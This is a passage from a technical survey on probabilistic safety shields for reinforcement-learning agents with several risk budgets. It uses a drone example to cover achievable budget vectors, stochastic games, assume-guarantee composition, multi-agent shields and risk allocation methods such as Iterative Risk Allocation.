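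A designer can use the first round as a quick check on any split. With equal weights, it finds the smallest sum of violation probabilities that any policy achieves, and the budgets must add up to at least this sum. The sum may be much larger than the smallest achievable probability of breaking at least one rule. If a power failure outside the agent's control breaks all three of the drone's rules on 0.8% of flights, achievable budgets must add up to at least 0.024, even if the drone breaks no rules on any other flight.

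Finding every achievable vector is harder than testing one. Etessami and colleagues construct models with n states and only two properties in which the number of corners grows like n raised to a multiple of log n. This is faster than any polynomial, so no algorithm can list all the corners in polynomial time. An algorithm can, however, compute a short list of points that comes within a factor of 1 + δ of every achievable vector, in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/δ. The factor applies to the probabilities of staying safe, so with δ = 0.01, a safety probability of 0.97 may come out as 0.960, which turns a crash risk of 0.03 into 0.04. Budgets of a few per cent therefore need a δ of about 0.001 or less.

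### A shield with one level for each property

A test at take-off only shows that some policy meets the budgets. A shield that lets the agent choose its own actions needs the achievable set in every state the agent may reach. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli construct such a shield in *SC2*. They know of no earlier shield that strictly guarantees several avoidance rules, each with its own probability.

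For such rules, the extended state (s, q_1, …, q_n) consists of the original state and one budget level per property. The paper uses the probability of staying safe, 1 − q_i, but this section uses the risk q_i because it makes the method easier to compare with the single-level shield. At each step the agent chooses a probability d(a) for each action a and a vector of next budget levels q′(a, s′) for each action and next state s′. The shield accepts the choice if two conditions hold.

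- The averaging rule holds for every property with the same mix of actions: Σ_a d(a) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · q′_i(a, s′) ≤ q_i for all i.
- Each vector q′(a, s′) lies in W(s′), the set of vectors that one policy can achieve from s′.

The second condition replaces the separate floors. To compute W, the designer applies a version of the equation for V to sets of vectors instead of single numbers. The set W(s) contains a vector (q_1, …, q_n) if some mix of actions and some next vectors in the sets W(s′) satisfy the averaging rule for all properties together. If s is a bad state for property i, q_i must be 1. The equations for V_1 and V_2 use the best action for each property separately, whereas W requires the same mix of actions for all properties.

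At the junction, this equation gives all pairs of levels with q_1 + q_2 ≥ 0.2. One step earlier, a drone with a budget of 0.05 for each property cannot choose a flight that always leads there, because its budgets sum to only 0.1. If a flight leads to the junction with probability 0.5 and otherwise to an open cell without risk, the drone may assign (0.1, 0.1) to the junction and (0, 0) to the open cell. The levels then average 0.05 for each property, so the shield allows the flight.

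The safety proof uses a theorem from *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025), which shows that if every step satisfies the local rules, the whole run satisfies the specification. For avoidance rules, the proof repeats the single-level induction for each property. The optimality result also extends to several levels. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the shield uses the exact sets W, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy of any kind that meets all the budgets.

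The shield also works with a smaller collection of sets than W, provided the agent can never get stuck. For every vector in a state's set, some choice must lead to vectors in the next states' sets. The paper calls such a collection inductive, but its definition reverses the inclusion. As printed, the definition would admit the collection of all vectors, including unachievable ones, which contradicts the lemma that every inductive collection contains only achievable vectors.

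Ohlmann and colleagues' algorithm approximates the sets conservatively, using lower bounds on the probabilities of staying safe. They prove that it finds a solution if some policy meets slightly stricter requirements. Budgets of 0.1 each at the junction fail this condition, because no policy stays strictly below both. A small conservative error could make the shield reject these budgets, so a designer should leave a margin.

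The SC2 shield also resolves the conflict between fallbacks. If the agent proposes a choice that breaks the rules, the shield mixes it with a stored choice that satisfies the rules for all properties, giving the agent's proposal as much weight as the rules allow. Such a stored choice always exists because the sets are inductive.

### What the experiments tested

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on media streaming, a grid with bombs and two versions of Pac-Man, much the same tasks as for the single-level shield. The nested safety rule required that, with probability at least 0.9 (0.5 in a second test), the agent never enter a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 0.6. For the drone, this would mean that on at least nine flights out of ten it never gets into a position where a human pilot should take over.

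Such a rule needs two levels, one for the outer probability and one for the inner, but both refer to the same set of unsafe states. The tests therefore show that an agent can learn with more than one level, even on a model with over 100,000 states, but they include no pair of rules that compete for the same actions, as the crash and battery rules do. The results are reward curves for the two versions of the rule, averaged over three training runs per task, or five for the larger Pac-Man, and they include no other method for comparison.

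Using several budgets would take more computation and memory. For three properties, four actions and five possible next cells, the agent has to choose 60 levels at every step, compared with 20 for a single property, in addition to its mix of actions. The shield also has to store a set of vectors for every state instead of one number, and the sets may have many corners. Above all, the equation for W requires a joint model, because the same mix of actions has to serve all the properties. In the earlier example with 1,000 states for each of three components, the shield could have to store sets for up to 10⁹ joint states.

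### Separate models with a shared fallback

Separate models are still enough when all the shields share one fallback policy f, which the designer fixes before building them. For a drone, f might be to return the way it came. For each property i, let F_i(s) be the probability that f violates the property when it starts in state s. Each component shield then uses F_i instead of V_i as the floor for its levels. This case follows from the averaging rule but does not come from these papers.

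Suppose the drone is in a state s where every level q_i is at least F_i(s). If it follows f and sets each next level to F_i(s′), every shield accepts this choice, for the same reason that a single shield always accepts its safest action. Every level is then at or above its floor in the next state too, so the drone always has a choice that all the shields accept, whatever the agent does in between. If the initial budgets satisfy ε_i ≥ F_i(s_0), each violation probability stays within its budget. When the agent proposes a choice that at least one shield rejects, f acts for that step.

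The designer can compute each F_i on the model for property i alone, provided that this model contains everything f uses to choose its actions and can predict its own variables without those in the other models. A fallback that depends only on the drone's cell meets the first requirement if all three models track the cell. If both requirements hold, the shields need one value for each state of each component model instead of a set of vectors for each joint state.

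The drawback is a higher floor. If f tosses a fair coin at the junction, the floors there are 0.1 for crashes and 0.1 for the battery. If f always takes the long way round, they are 0 and 0.2, and the shields then reject some achievable budgets, such as 0.2 for crashes and 0 for the battery. With action c as the fallback, both floors drop to 0.02, and budgets of 0.05 each let the agent sometimes use a and b as well. For example, it can choose the gap on about one flight in six and otherwise turn back, which gives a crash risk of 0.05.

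If a single policy achieves the lowest violation probability for every property from every state, then F_i equals V_i, and the achievable budgets are exactly those that each shield would accept on its own. A drone has such a policy if it can land from any state with no risk of violating any of its rules.

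## Shields that face an opponent or other agents

An MDP needs a probability for everything the agent does not control. Weather records can provide one for a gust of wind, but nobody can say how likely a helicopter pilot is to cross a drone's path. The designer can instead treat the pilot as an opponent who always makes the worst move for the drone. The shield's bound then holds whatever the pilot does, but adding separate risks wastes more of the risk budget.

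### Risk in a stochastic game

In a turn-based stochastic game, every state belongs to the agent, to the opponent or to chance. The agent picks the next state in its own states, the opponent does so in the opponent's states, and a known probability distribution does so in the chance states. Once both sides have fixed their policies, π for the agent and τ for the opponent, every event has a definite probability. The lowest violation probability that the agent can enforce from state s is

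V_i(s) = min_π max_τ P_π,τ(A_i).

It equals 1 on the bad states. Elsewhere it satisfies one of three equations, in which s′ ranges over the possible next states:

- V_i(s) = min_s′ V_i(s′) in the agent's states;
- V_i(s) = max_s′ V_i(s′) in the opponent's states;
- V_i(s) = Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · V_i(s′) in the chance states.

With a single property, it doesn't matter which side commits to its policy first, and neither side gains from memory or randomness. Winkler and Weininger (2021) note in *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* that no known algorithm solves every such game in polynomial time, although linear programming does so for MDPs. In practice, designers apply the equations repeatedly, as they do for an MDP.

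In a game, the shield that carries a budget level needs another rule: in an opponent state, it must give every possible next state a level no higher than the current one. This rule follows from the induction behind the shield's bound and does not come from a published source. Suppose the level is 0.05 and the next state is either harmless or has a lowest achievable risk of 0.08. If chance picks each with probability 0.5, the levels 0 and 0.08 average 0.04, and the shield accepts them. If the pilot picks, the pilot can always choose the riskier state, so 0.08 is too high and the shield has to keep the drone from entering the opponent state at level 0.05.

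### How Tempest builds a shield from a game

*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source tool that computes shields from such games. It extends Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in models with random events. The designer describes the game, divides its players into two teams, marks the bad states and sets a horizon of k steps. TEMPEST then computes the safety value of every action, which is the highest probability of staying safe for k steps after taking that action, against the other team's most harmful moves.

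The designer chooses either an absolute threshold γ, which blocks every action with a safety value below γ, or a relative threshold λ, which blocks every action with a safety value below λ times the best value available in that state. The resulting table lists the allowed actions in each state with their safety values for a pre-shield, or the action to carry out for each action the agent might propose for a post-shield.

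The Tempest shield's relative threshold compares probabilities of staying safe, while that of Jansen and colleagues compares risks. At λ = 0.9, if some action is perfectly safe, the Tempest shield also allows actions with a risk of up to 0.1, which the rule of Jansen and colleagues would block. Both thresholds apply to single actions, so neither limits the risk over a whole run.

Pranger and colleagues tested the tool on a robot that shares a warehouse with other robots. They used a horizon of 14 steps, a λ of 0.9 and floor plans with 6 to 60 shelves, which gave games of 5,184 to 186,624 states. The tool can also build shields that keep a long-run average cost low, for example by overruling a traffic light only when the queues justify it. When there are several such costs, it minimises their weighted sum and sets no separate limit on any of them. The method assumes that both teams always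 see the complete state of the game.

### Slack from the opponent's choice

Suppose the drone approaches its landing site and the pilot has two possible moves. Move L crosses the drone's path and causes a crash with probability 0.1. Move R occupies the landing pad, and the drone then runs out of battery with probability 0.1. The worst case is 0.1 for each property, and the two add up to 0.2. But the pilot can make only one of the moves. If the pilot chooses L with probability x, then

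P(A_1) = 0.1x and P(A_2) = 0.1(1 − x),

and no flight breaks both rules. The probability of at least one violation is exactly 0.1 for every x.

The union bound is not to blame here, because it is exact for each policy of the pilot. The loss comes from a second step. For every opponent policy τ,

P_τ(A_1 or … or A_n) ≤ Σ_i P_τ(A_i) ≤ Σ_i max_τ′ P_τ′(A_i).

The first step, the union bound, overestimates the risk only if violations coincide. The second, which takes the worst case for each property separately, overestimates it whenever the opponent's worst move differs between properties. With n properties and n moves that each threaten a different property with probability 0.1, the separate worst cases add up to 0.1n, but the true worst case is 0.1, so the sum is n times too large. It cannot be more than n times too large, even if both steps overestimate, because no single property's worst case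 is larger than the joint one.

Relative to the true risk, this slack stays the same when the risks become smaller. If each move threatened the drone with a probability of 0.0001, the sum would still be twice the true value. The designer can remove the slack by learning how the pilot behaves. If the designer knows that the pilot chooses each move half the time, the two risks are 0.05 each and their sum is exact.

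Computing both shields on one joint model does not help if each property keeps its own budget. Winkler and Weininger describe a method, which goes back to Chen and colleagues (2013), for computing the budgets that the agent can meet against every opponent. It works backwards from the end of the run. In a chance state it averages the sets of achievable budget vectors of the next states, and in an agent state it takes those sets and all mixtures between them. In an opponent state it keeps only the vectors that all the next states share. After L the crash budget must be at least 0.1, and after R the battery budget must be at least 0.1, so in the pilot's state both conditions apply and the budgets must add up to at least 0.2. If the drone made the choice itself, a sum of 0.1 would be enough.

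A joint shield avoids the loss by limiting the probability of at least one violation. With a global tolerance of 0.15, it lets the drone approach the landing site, whereas component shields must keep the drone away however the designer splits the 0.15 among them.

### The agent as its own opponent

An agent that chooses freely behind a shield has the same effect as the pilot. The shield's bound must hold for every policy the shield allows, so the designer must assume the most dangerous one. The offline construction of Heck and colleagues does this by taking the riskiest allowed choice at each history, as an opponent would.

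This explains the loss at the junction between the two buildings, where the component budgets had to add up to twice the joint tolerance before the shields allowed the same choices. Each shield had to guard against an agent that always takes the option that threatens that shield's property. With n options that each threaten a different property, the budgets must add up to n times the joint tolerance.

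The consequences differ because a shield can restrict the agent but not the pilot. Suppose the drone can choose a shortcut along a wall with a crash risk of 0.1, a long route that empties the battery with probability 0.1, or a harmless third option. With budgets of 0.05 each, the two shields let the drone take the shortcut on up to half of its flights and the long route on up to half. This limits the drone's choices but keeps both risks within budget. If the pilot chooses the route instead, no shield can meet these budgets.

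### Several probability limits against an opponent

With several properties, it matters which side commits first, as in a small game from Winkler and Weininger. Their agent wants to reach one of two targets, but the same game works for two violations. A fair coin decides whether the drone or the pilot chooses between L and R. If the drone first commits to choosing L with probability x, the pilot can raise the crash risk to 0.05x + 0.05 or the battery risk to 0.05(1 − x) + 0.05. The two budgets must therefore total at least 0.15. If the drone knew the pilot's policy first, it could choose L exactly as often as the pilot chooses R, and both risks would be 0.05.

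A shield has to work for pilots that its designer has never met, so the first order is the relevant one. Winkler and Weininger mention a case where extra sensors justify the second order. The occupants of a house open and close its doors, and the heating system can react to the doors once it can observe them.

Randomness also becomes important, because it can reduce the memory an agent needs. Consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions, 1 and 2. Each time, the run ends with probability 0.5 in a violation of the property with the same number, and otherwise the agent chooses again. If the risk budgets are x and 1 − x, the agent must hit both exactly, because the two risks sum to 1. It can do this without memory by picking action 1 with probability x every time. An agent that cannot randomise has to follow the binary digits of x, because choosing action 1 on the k-th occasion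 adds 2^−k to the first risk. Winkler and Weininger prove that for some x such an agent needs infinite memory.

Chen and colleagues showed that, if neither the agent nor its opponent may randomise, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent can meet several probability limits at once. If they may randomise, an algorithm can approximate the achievable limits for reaching several targets to any precision, but it is not known whether an algorithm can decide the question exactly. A shield designer can allow for the approximation error by leaving a small margin in each budget.

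More is known about requirements that mention only probability one or non-zero probability. In *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) prove that when the agent must meet several such requirements at once, the order of commitment again does not matter. Deciding whether the agent can succeed is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and all known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time. If the requirements combine "and" with "or" and use both kinds of probability, the order matters and the problem becomes harder.

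Goals that the agent has to reach, such as visiting each of n delivery points, are hard to combine because the agent may have to remember which points it has already visited, and there are 2^n possible combinations. Avoidance rules with zero budgets are easy to combine, since the designer can merge all the bad states into one set. Requirements for a non-zero probability also combine easily. Graf and colleagues show that if the agent can meet each one separately, it can meet them all by picking one of the policies that do so at random at the start. Budgets do not combine this way, because the random pick also mixes in the risks of the other policies.

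### Ranking the properties instead of splitting a budget

A designer who ranks the properties doesn't need to divide the risk budget among them. The agent first minimises the probability of a crash. Among the policies that achieve this minimum, it then minimises the probability of entering the no-fly zone, and among those that remain, the battery risk. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) studies games with such rankings, and Winkler and Weininger note that these games reduce to games with a single objective.

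For avoidance rules, the reduction follows from the equations for V. The designer computes V_1, deletes every agent action that does not achieve it, computes V_2 on the remaining game, and so on. If a run can continue after a violation, the model must also record which rules it has already broken. Each round is an ordinary single-property game, so the method avoids the questions about memory and decidability that arise with several limits.

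But a ranking does not limit the total risk. At the junction, the long way round never causes a crash and empties the battery with probability 0.2, while turning back violates each property with probability 0.02. A ranking that puts crashes first removes turning back, because 0.02 is more than zero. The drone then takes the long way, with a total risk of 0.2, although turning back would have met a tolerance of 0.05. The ranking also leaves the agent almost no freedom, since only the safest actions remain after each round. It is better suited to choosing a fallback action when several fit within the budgets.

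### Rules for joining guarantees about parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning reduces the need for worst-case assumptions about the rest of a system. The designer proves that one part behaves well if another part satisfies an assumption, and separately proves that the other part satisfies it. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, attach a probability to each assumption.

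In one example, a controller has to warn a device before shutting it down, but omits the warning with probability 0.2. The device always powers down correctly if it has been warned, and otherwise fails with probability 0.1.

1. Show on the controller's model that the warning comes first with probability at least 0.8.
2. Show on the device's model that in every behaviour in which this holds, the device fails with probability at most 0.02.

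The whole system then fails with probability at most 0.02. The second step is to check whether a policy can keep one probability within a limit while pushing another above a limit, which a linear programme can do, as in the test for achievable budget vectors. A designer who instead counted a missing warning as a failure would get a bound of 0.2.

The rule can pass a probability along a chain of parts, with each part's guarantee supporting the next. A circular version covers cases in which the first part's guarantee holds only if the second part behaves in a certain way. The designer first proves, without any assumptions, that the second part behaves this way, which avoids circular reasoning.

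Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared the method with checking the whole model, using two protocols. In the first, three computers use random coin flips to reach agreement, and an error occurs if they don't agree in time. In the second, a new computer on a network picks an address, and an error occurs if that address is already in use.

| Protocol | States in the whole model | Whole model: seconds | Whole model: error probability | In parts: seconds | In parts: error bound |
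|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, small | 1.4 million | 18,971 | 0.229 | 30 | 0.229 |
| Agreement, large | 2.0 billion | out of memory | | 472 | 0.00062 |
| Address, 4 probes | 314,000 | 104 | 0.00000073 | 22 | 0.00031 |
| Address, 8 probes | 1.9 million | 592 | 0.00000000095 | 108 | 0.0000090 |

The bound for the small agreement protocol was exact. The bounds for the address protocol were about 400 and 9,000 times too high. They may still be good enough for an operator with a tolerance of 0.001, but they show how much information a promise can leave out.

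One of the rules multiplies probabilities. If two parts share no actions and each fails with probability at most 0.05, both fail with probability at most 0.0025. This helps with backups, where the system is safe if at least one part works. A global tolerance instead limits the risk that at least one part fails. Multiplying the probabilities of staying safe bounds that risk at 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, compared with 0.10 from adding the two failure probabilities.

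Both products hold even if one agent operates the two parts, provided that each worst case holds from the start without any assumption. In that case, the product of the two worst-case risks can never rise on average, whichever part moves next. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also state their rule for parts that rest on assumptions, where it can fail. Suppose one agent flies two drones, and each drone breaks its safety rule exactly when the agent makes a wrong move with it. For each drone, an assumption limits the probability of a wrong move to 0.2. Their rule then gives a bound of 0.04 on the probability that both drones break their safety rules. But the agent can toss one weighted coin and, with probability 0.2, make both wrong moves. Both assumptions still hold, and both drones break their safety rules on 20% of runs.

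A budget level is a limit of this second kind, because the agent can toss a coin and divide its level between the outcomes. One can multiply the risks of two shields only if separate agents operate the parts, share no coin, and know nothing about each other's run.

Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche (2014), in *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, extended such rules from checking finished systems to designing controllers for games. Their later report, *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* (2016), proves that any sound rule for combining guarantees about finished systems is also sound for combining controllers, if each controller keeps control of its own moves in the combined game. The designer can therefore solve one small game per part and run the resulting controllers side by side.

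Under the simplest rule in the report, if each part meets its own requirement, the combined system meets them all. With risk budgets of 0.03 and 0.02, both limits hold in the combined system, so by the union bound the probability of violating either requirement is at most 0.05. A second rule lets one part rely on another's guarantee. For example, suppose a drone always announces its arrival in time, a charging station keeps a pad free for any drone that has announced itself, and the drone never runs out of battery if it finds a free pad. It follows that the drone never runs out of battery. Each step can also have a probability limit.

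A requirement such as "if the pad is free, the battery lasts" means that either the pad is not free or the battery lasts. Winkler and Weininger study such either-or requirements. The agent needs no randomness to meet one, but with n alternatives it may need up to 2^n − 1 memory states.

Basset and colleagues point out that their rules can miss solutions. Each controller sees only the history of its own part and treats the other parts as opponents, so separate controllers may be unable to meet a requirement that one central controller could meet. The promises limit this loss by ruling out the worst behaviour of the other parts.

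### Several agents, each with its own shield

Brorholt and colleagues build shields that tolerate no risk for several agents, where each shield can rely on guarantees from the others. In their line of cars, each car's shield uses the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. No such shield exists for a car in the middle without further assumptions, because the car behind may hit it, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control its distance to the car in front. The designer therefore assumes, when building each shield, that the car behind will not cause a collision, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this.

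Each agent may rely only on the guarantees of agents earlier in a fixed order, so no two agents depend on each other's guarantees for safety. Brorholt and colleagues computed one such shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

They also trained the cars one after another, in an order that matched the dependencies between them. They measured performance by the sum of the gaps between cars over 100 seconds, where lower is better. With shields and this training order, the sum fell to 26,435. A single shielded policy for all the cars did hardly better than random driving, which scored 71,871. The best unshielded policy reached 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing.

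A second test involved ten production units in a chemical plant, each with a storage tank. A unit observes only its own tank and can open or close its inflows, but not its outflows. The tanks must not overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run dry. One of these two cannot ensure this alone, because its outside supplier cannot meet the demand, so its shield relies on a guarantee that the units upstream will not run dry. Computing all the shields took less than a second. Training the units in order reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a central policy and 291 for the best unshielded agents.

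Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, consider robots that cannot communicate and see only the cells around them. The designer writes down which joint states are safe and in what order the robots may pass through them. A program turns this description into a shield for the whole group and then into a local shield for each robot. Each local shield keeps a list of the situations that fit what its robot has seen and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

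The program has to divide the safe joint actions among the robots. If either of two robots may enter a cell but not both, the program must let one enter and make the other wait, because each robot acts without information about the other's action. It chooses the division that allows the most joint actions. Several divisions can be equally good, as can several splits of a risk budget.

Yang and Yoshida tested robots that moved at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. A shield fails when it cannot offer a robot any action with a safety guarantee.

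| Robots | Cells visible in each direction | Shield | Collisions | Shield failures | All robots reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Neither shield let the robots collide, but the cautious one mostly kept them standing still. The permissive one's failures rose quickly when the robots saw less. Yang and Yoshida name probabilistic shields as future work. Neither they nor Brorholt and colleagues divide a risk budget among agents, so the following calculations come from the union bound.

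### A budget for each agent

Suppose four drones share an area and the operator accepts a probability of 0.06 that any two of them collide. Four drones form six pairs, so an even split gives each pair a budget of 0.01. Each drone belongs to three pairs. If its shield counts the full budget of each pair, the total is 0.03 per drone and 0.12 for all four. This is twice the tolerance because each pair is counted once for each of its two drones. A designer who missed the double counting would cut each pair's budget to 0.005 and restrict the drones unnecessarily.

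Each pair's risk is counted only once if a single drone in the pair is responsible for it. The designer can number the drones and make the lower-numbered one in each pair responsible, so that the four drones' shares of the risk are 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Similarly, in the line of cars, only the following car is responsible for a crash. The responsible drone must keep its distance whatever the other does, unless the other is guaranteed not to ram it. If that guarantee can fail with some probability, this probability must be added to the sum as well.

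Alternatively, each partner can pay half, which makes 0.015 per drone. For this to be sound, every collision must involve a mistake by at least one of the two. One way to ensure this is to give each drone a rule of its own, such as staying inside its assigned corridor, and to choose the corridors so that drones that stay inside them cannot collide. Let D_j be the event that drone j ever leaves its corridor. Then

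P(any collision) ≤ P(D_1) + P(D_2) + P(D_3) + P(D_4).

The sum has four terms, one per drone, and each drone gets 0.015. A drone no longer has to reserve 0.005 for each of its three partners, so it can use all 0.015 on one risky stretch. With ten drones, the sum would have ten terms, while a sum over pairs would have 45. Drones with difficult routes can receive larger shares, and some methods for dividing the budget move risk between agents.

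The bound is looser when most departures from a corridor are harmless, because it counts every departure as a collision. The designer can tighten it by leaving an empty strip between the corridors, wide enough that two drones can collide only if both leave their own. If the drones fly independently and each leaves its corridor with probability at most δ, each pair collides with probability at most δ², and the probability of a collision among the six pairs is at most 6δ². A tolerance of 0.06 then allows δ = 0.1, more than six times the earlier share. But a single gust can push two drones out at once, and drones that react to each other are not independent. In either case the designer has to go back to summing the four separate risks.

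## Choosing the split: risk allocation

If the budgets must add up to Λ, the designer has to decide how much each property gets. Engineers who plan vehicle routes have worked on this problem since 2008 under the name risk allocation. Their planners fix a course in advance instead of filtering an agent's actions, but they also divide one tolerance among many constraints, and most of their results carry over to shields.

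### How a budget becomes a safety margin

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. A joint chance constraint covers several conditions at once, such as staying clear of every wall at every time step. The exact probability that all the conditions hold is hard to compute because the vehicle's errors at different times depend on each other. Planners therefore use the union bound to replace the joint constraint with single constraints whose budgets ε_i add up to at most Λ.

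A single constraint is easy to handle if the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose wind scatters the drone around its planned position with a standard deviation of σ_i in the direction of wall i. The probability that the drone is beyond the wall is at most ε_i exactly when the planned position keeps a distance of at least

m_i = σ_i · z(1 − ε_i)

from the wall. Here z(p) is the normal quantile, the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error stays below with probability p. With σ_i = 2 metres, a budget of 0.03 requires a margin of 3.8 metres, and a budget of 0.05 requires 3.3 metres. The planner can then ignore the wind and look for the best path that keeps these distances.

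The margin grows slowly as the budget shrinks. The quantile is 2.05 for a budget of 0.02, 2.88 for 0.002 and 3.54 for 0.0002. Cutting a constraint's budget from 0.02 to 0.002 therefore widens its margin by only 40%, and the wider margin does not reduce performance where the vehicle has room to spare.

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, illustrate risk allocation with a racing car that has to finish quickly while keeping the probability of a crash below 0.1%. A driver who keeps the same distance from the wall everywhere wastes risk on the straights, where driving closer to the wall saves no time. A better driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and a narrow one at the corners.

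### Iterative Risk Allocation

Ono and Williams turned this idea into an algorithm called Iterative Risk Allocation. A constraint binds if the best plan touches its margin. The algorithm moves risk from constraints that do not bind to those that do:

1. Give each of the N constraints a budget of Λ/N.
2. Compute the margins and find the best plan that keeps them.
3. For each constraint that does not bind, compute the probability ρ_i with which the plan really violates it. This is below ε_i. Replace ε_i with α·ε_i + (1 − α)·ρ_i, where α is a number between 0 and 1.
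4. Divide the freed risk equally among the constraints that bind.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when the plan no longer improves, or when all constraints bind or none does.

The plan can't get worse from one round to the next. Step 3 widens only margins that the plan does not touch, and never far enough to reach it, so the same plan is still the best one. Step 4 narrows the margins that restrict the plan, which can only add options.

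Suppose Λ is 0.02 and there are ten constraints, of which only one binds, because the other nine walls are so far away that the drone has practically no chance of hitting them. The even split gives each constraint 0.002, so the binding one has a margin of 2.88 standard deviations. With α = 0.3, the first round cuts the other nine budgets to 0.0006 and raises the binding one to 0.0146, which narrows its margin to 2.18. The next two rounds narrow it to 2.09 and 2.06. The limit is 2.05, the margin when the binding constraint has the whole 0.02, which is 29% smaller than under the even split. With a hundred constraints and still only one binding, the margin would start at 3.54 and shrink by 42%.

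The gain is much smaller if every constraint binds. Suppose there are two constraints, with standard deviations of 1 and 4, and the plan worsens as the sum of their margins grows. The even split of 0.01 each gives a sum of (1 + 4) × 2.326 = 11.63. The best split gives 0.0034 to the first constraint and 0.0166 to the second, which lowers the sum only to about 11.23. Iterative Risk Allocation does not achieve even this 3.5% gain, because both constraints bind from the start, so it stops in the first round.

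Later in 2008, Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, proved that the problem of choosing the split is convex if the plan's cost is convex and Λ is at most 0.5. Averaging two splits then gives a result at least as good as the average of their results, so a split that no small change can improve is the best overall. Standard optimisation methods can find it, although Iterative Risk Allocation itself is not guaranteed to.

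The two papers tested the algorithm at a tolerance of 0.05. In the first test, an underwater vehicle had to stay as close as possible to the real seafloor of Monterey Bay for 20 time steps without hitting it. The second test used 237 random problems in which a controller had to keep an object between two limits for ten steps with as little effort as possible. The papers compared the algorithm with three other methods. The ellipsoidal method keeps a whole region of likely errors clear of the limits. Subgradient search adjusts the split by following the slope of the cost. Particle control simulates a sample of disturbances and lets the plan fail in only a small share of them.

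| Method | Vehicle: mean height above seafloor | Crash probability | Seconds | Random problems: control effort | Violation probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal | 99.3 | below 0.00001 | 1.9 | 0.350 | below 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| Iterative Risk Allocation | 55.2 | 0.037 | 4.1 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.33 |
| Subgradient search | | | | 0.098 | 0.018 | 26.4 |
| Particle control | 51.1 | 0.085 | 481 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 212 |

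Particle control flew the vehicle lower but exceeded the risk tolerance, because it used only 20 samples. The best plan that respects the tolerance lies between that plan and the one from Iterative Risk Allocation, so Iterative Risk Allocation was within 10% of the best. Neither test included the union bound with an even split, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from reallocating risk and how much came from dropping the ellipsoidal method.

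### Dividing risk over a planning horizon

The split also determines which steps of a plan get the risk. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) measured the effect for a controller that predicts four steps ahead. Each margin was one of the largest errors among 120 past predictions, rather than a value computed from a normal distribution. The controller applied the largest constant input that kept the predicted output below a limit by at least these margins. All three splits had a total risk budget of 0.22.

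| Budgets for steps 1 to 4 | Mean input | Probability of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.349 | 0.0174 |
| 0.055 each | 0.333 | 0.0123 |
| 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.237 | 0.0025 |

Prediction errors grow the further ahead the model predicts, and a constant input keeps pushing the output up, so the limit probably binds at the last step. Moving risk towards that step raised the input by 5% compared with the even split, while moving risk away from it cut the input by 29%. In this test, avoiding a bad split mattered more than finding the best one. The true probabilities are far below 0.22, partly because most steps are not close to the limit and partly because Calafiore chose the margins so that the bound holds with more than 90% confidence.

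A vehicle can also reduce σ_i by correcting its course more strongly. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) let the planner choose the strength of these corrections together with the path, and used Iterative Risk Allocation to choose the split. They applied the method to a spacecraft that must approach another while staying inside a cone, a problem for which earlier work had split the risk evenly.

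Methods of this kind alternate between the split and the corrections, holding one fixed while they improve the other. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* argues that such a scheme may not reach even a locally best solution. The paper optimises both together for model predictive control, in which a controller plans some steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. This joint problem is non-convex because the margin is the product of the spread, which depends on the corrections, and the quantile, which depends on the split. The paper's method prepares 125 correction rules in advance, lets the solver pick one, and replaces the quantile with a conservative convex approximation.

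They tested three versions of the method on a vehicle that planned ten steps ahead with a total tolerance of 0.15. Without obstacles, the versions took 0.31 to 0.73 seconds per planning step, compared with 1.40 seconds for trying all 125 rules in turn. With one obstacle, they took 0.35 to 9.2 seconds, compared with 224 seconds for trying every rule. If the time step of 0.1 in the vehicle's model is in seconds, even the fastest version is too slow to replan at every step. The extra computation lets the split adapt to the situation, whereas a fixed split assigns the same risk to an obstacle whether it is near or far.

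### What a shield designer should maximise

A shield's budget determines which policies it allows, and there is no distance to adjust. To compare splits, the designer must first decide what a good split should maximise.

The obvious way to choose the split is to maximise the agent's reward. Reward reflects what each budget allows the agent to do, but it ties the split to one task. Maximising the share of actions that the shields leave unchanged requires no reward function, but it counts every action equally. If the battery shield blocks ten minor detours per flight and the crash shield blocks one shortcut that would save four minutes, this measure favours giving more of the risk budget to the battery shield.

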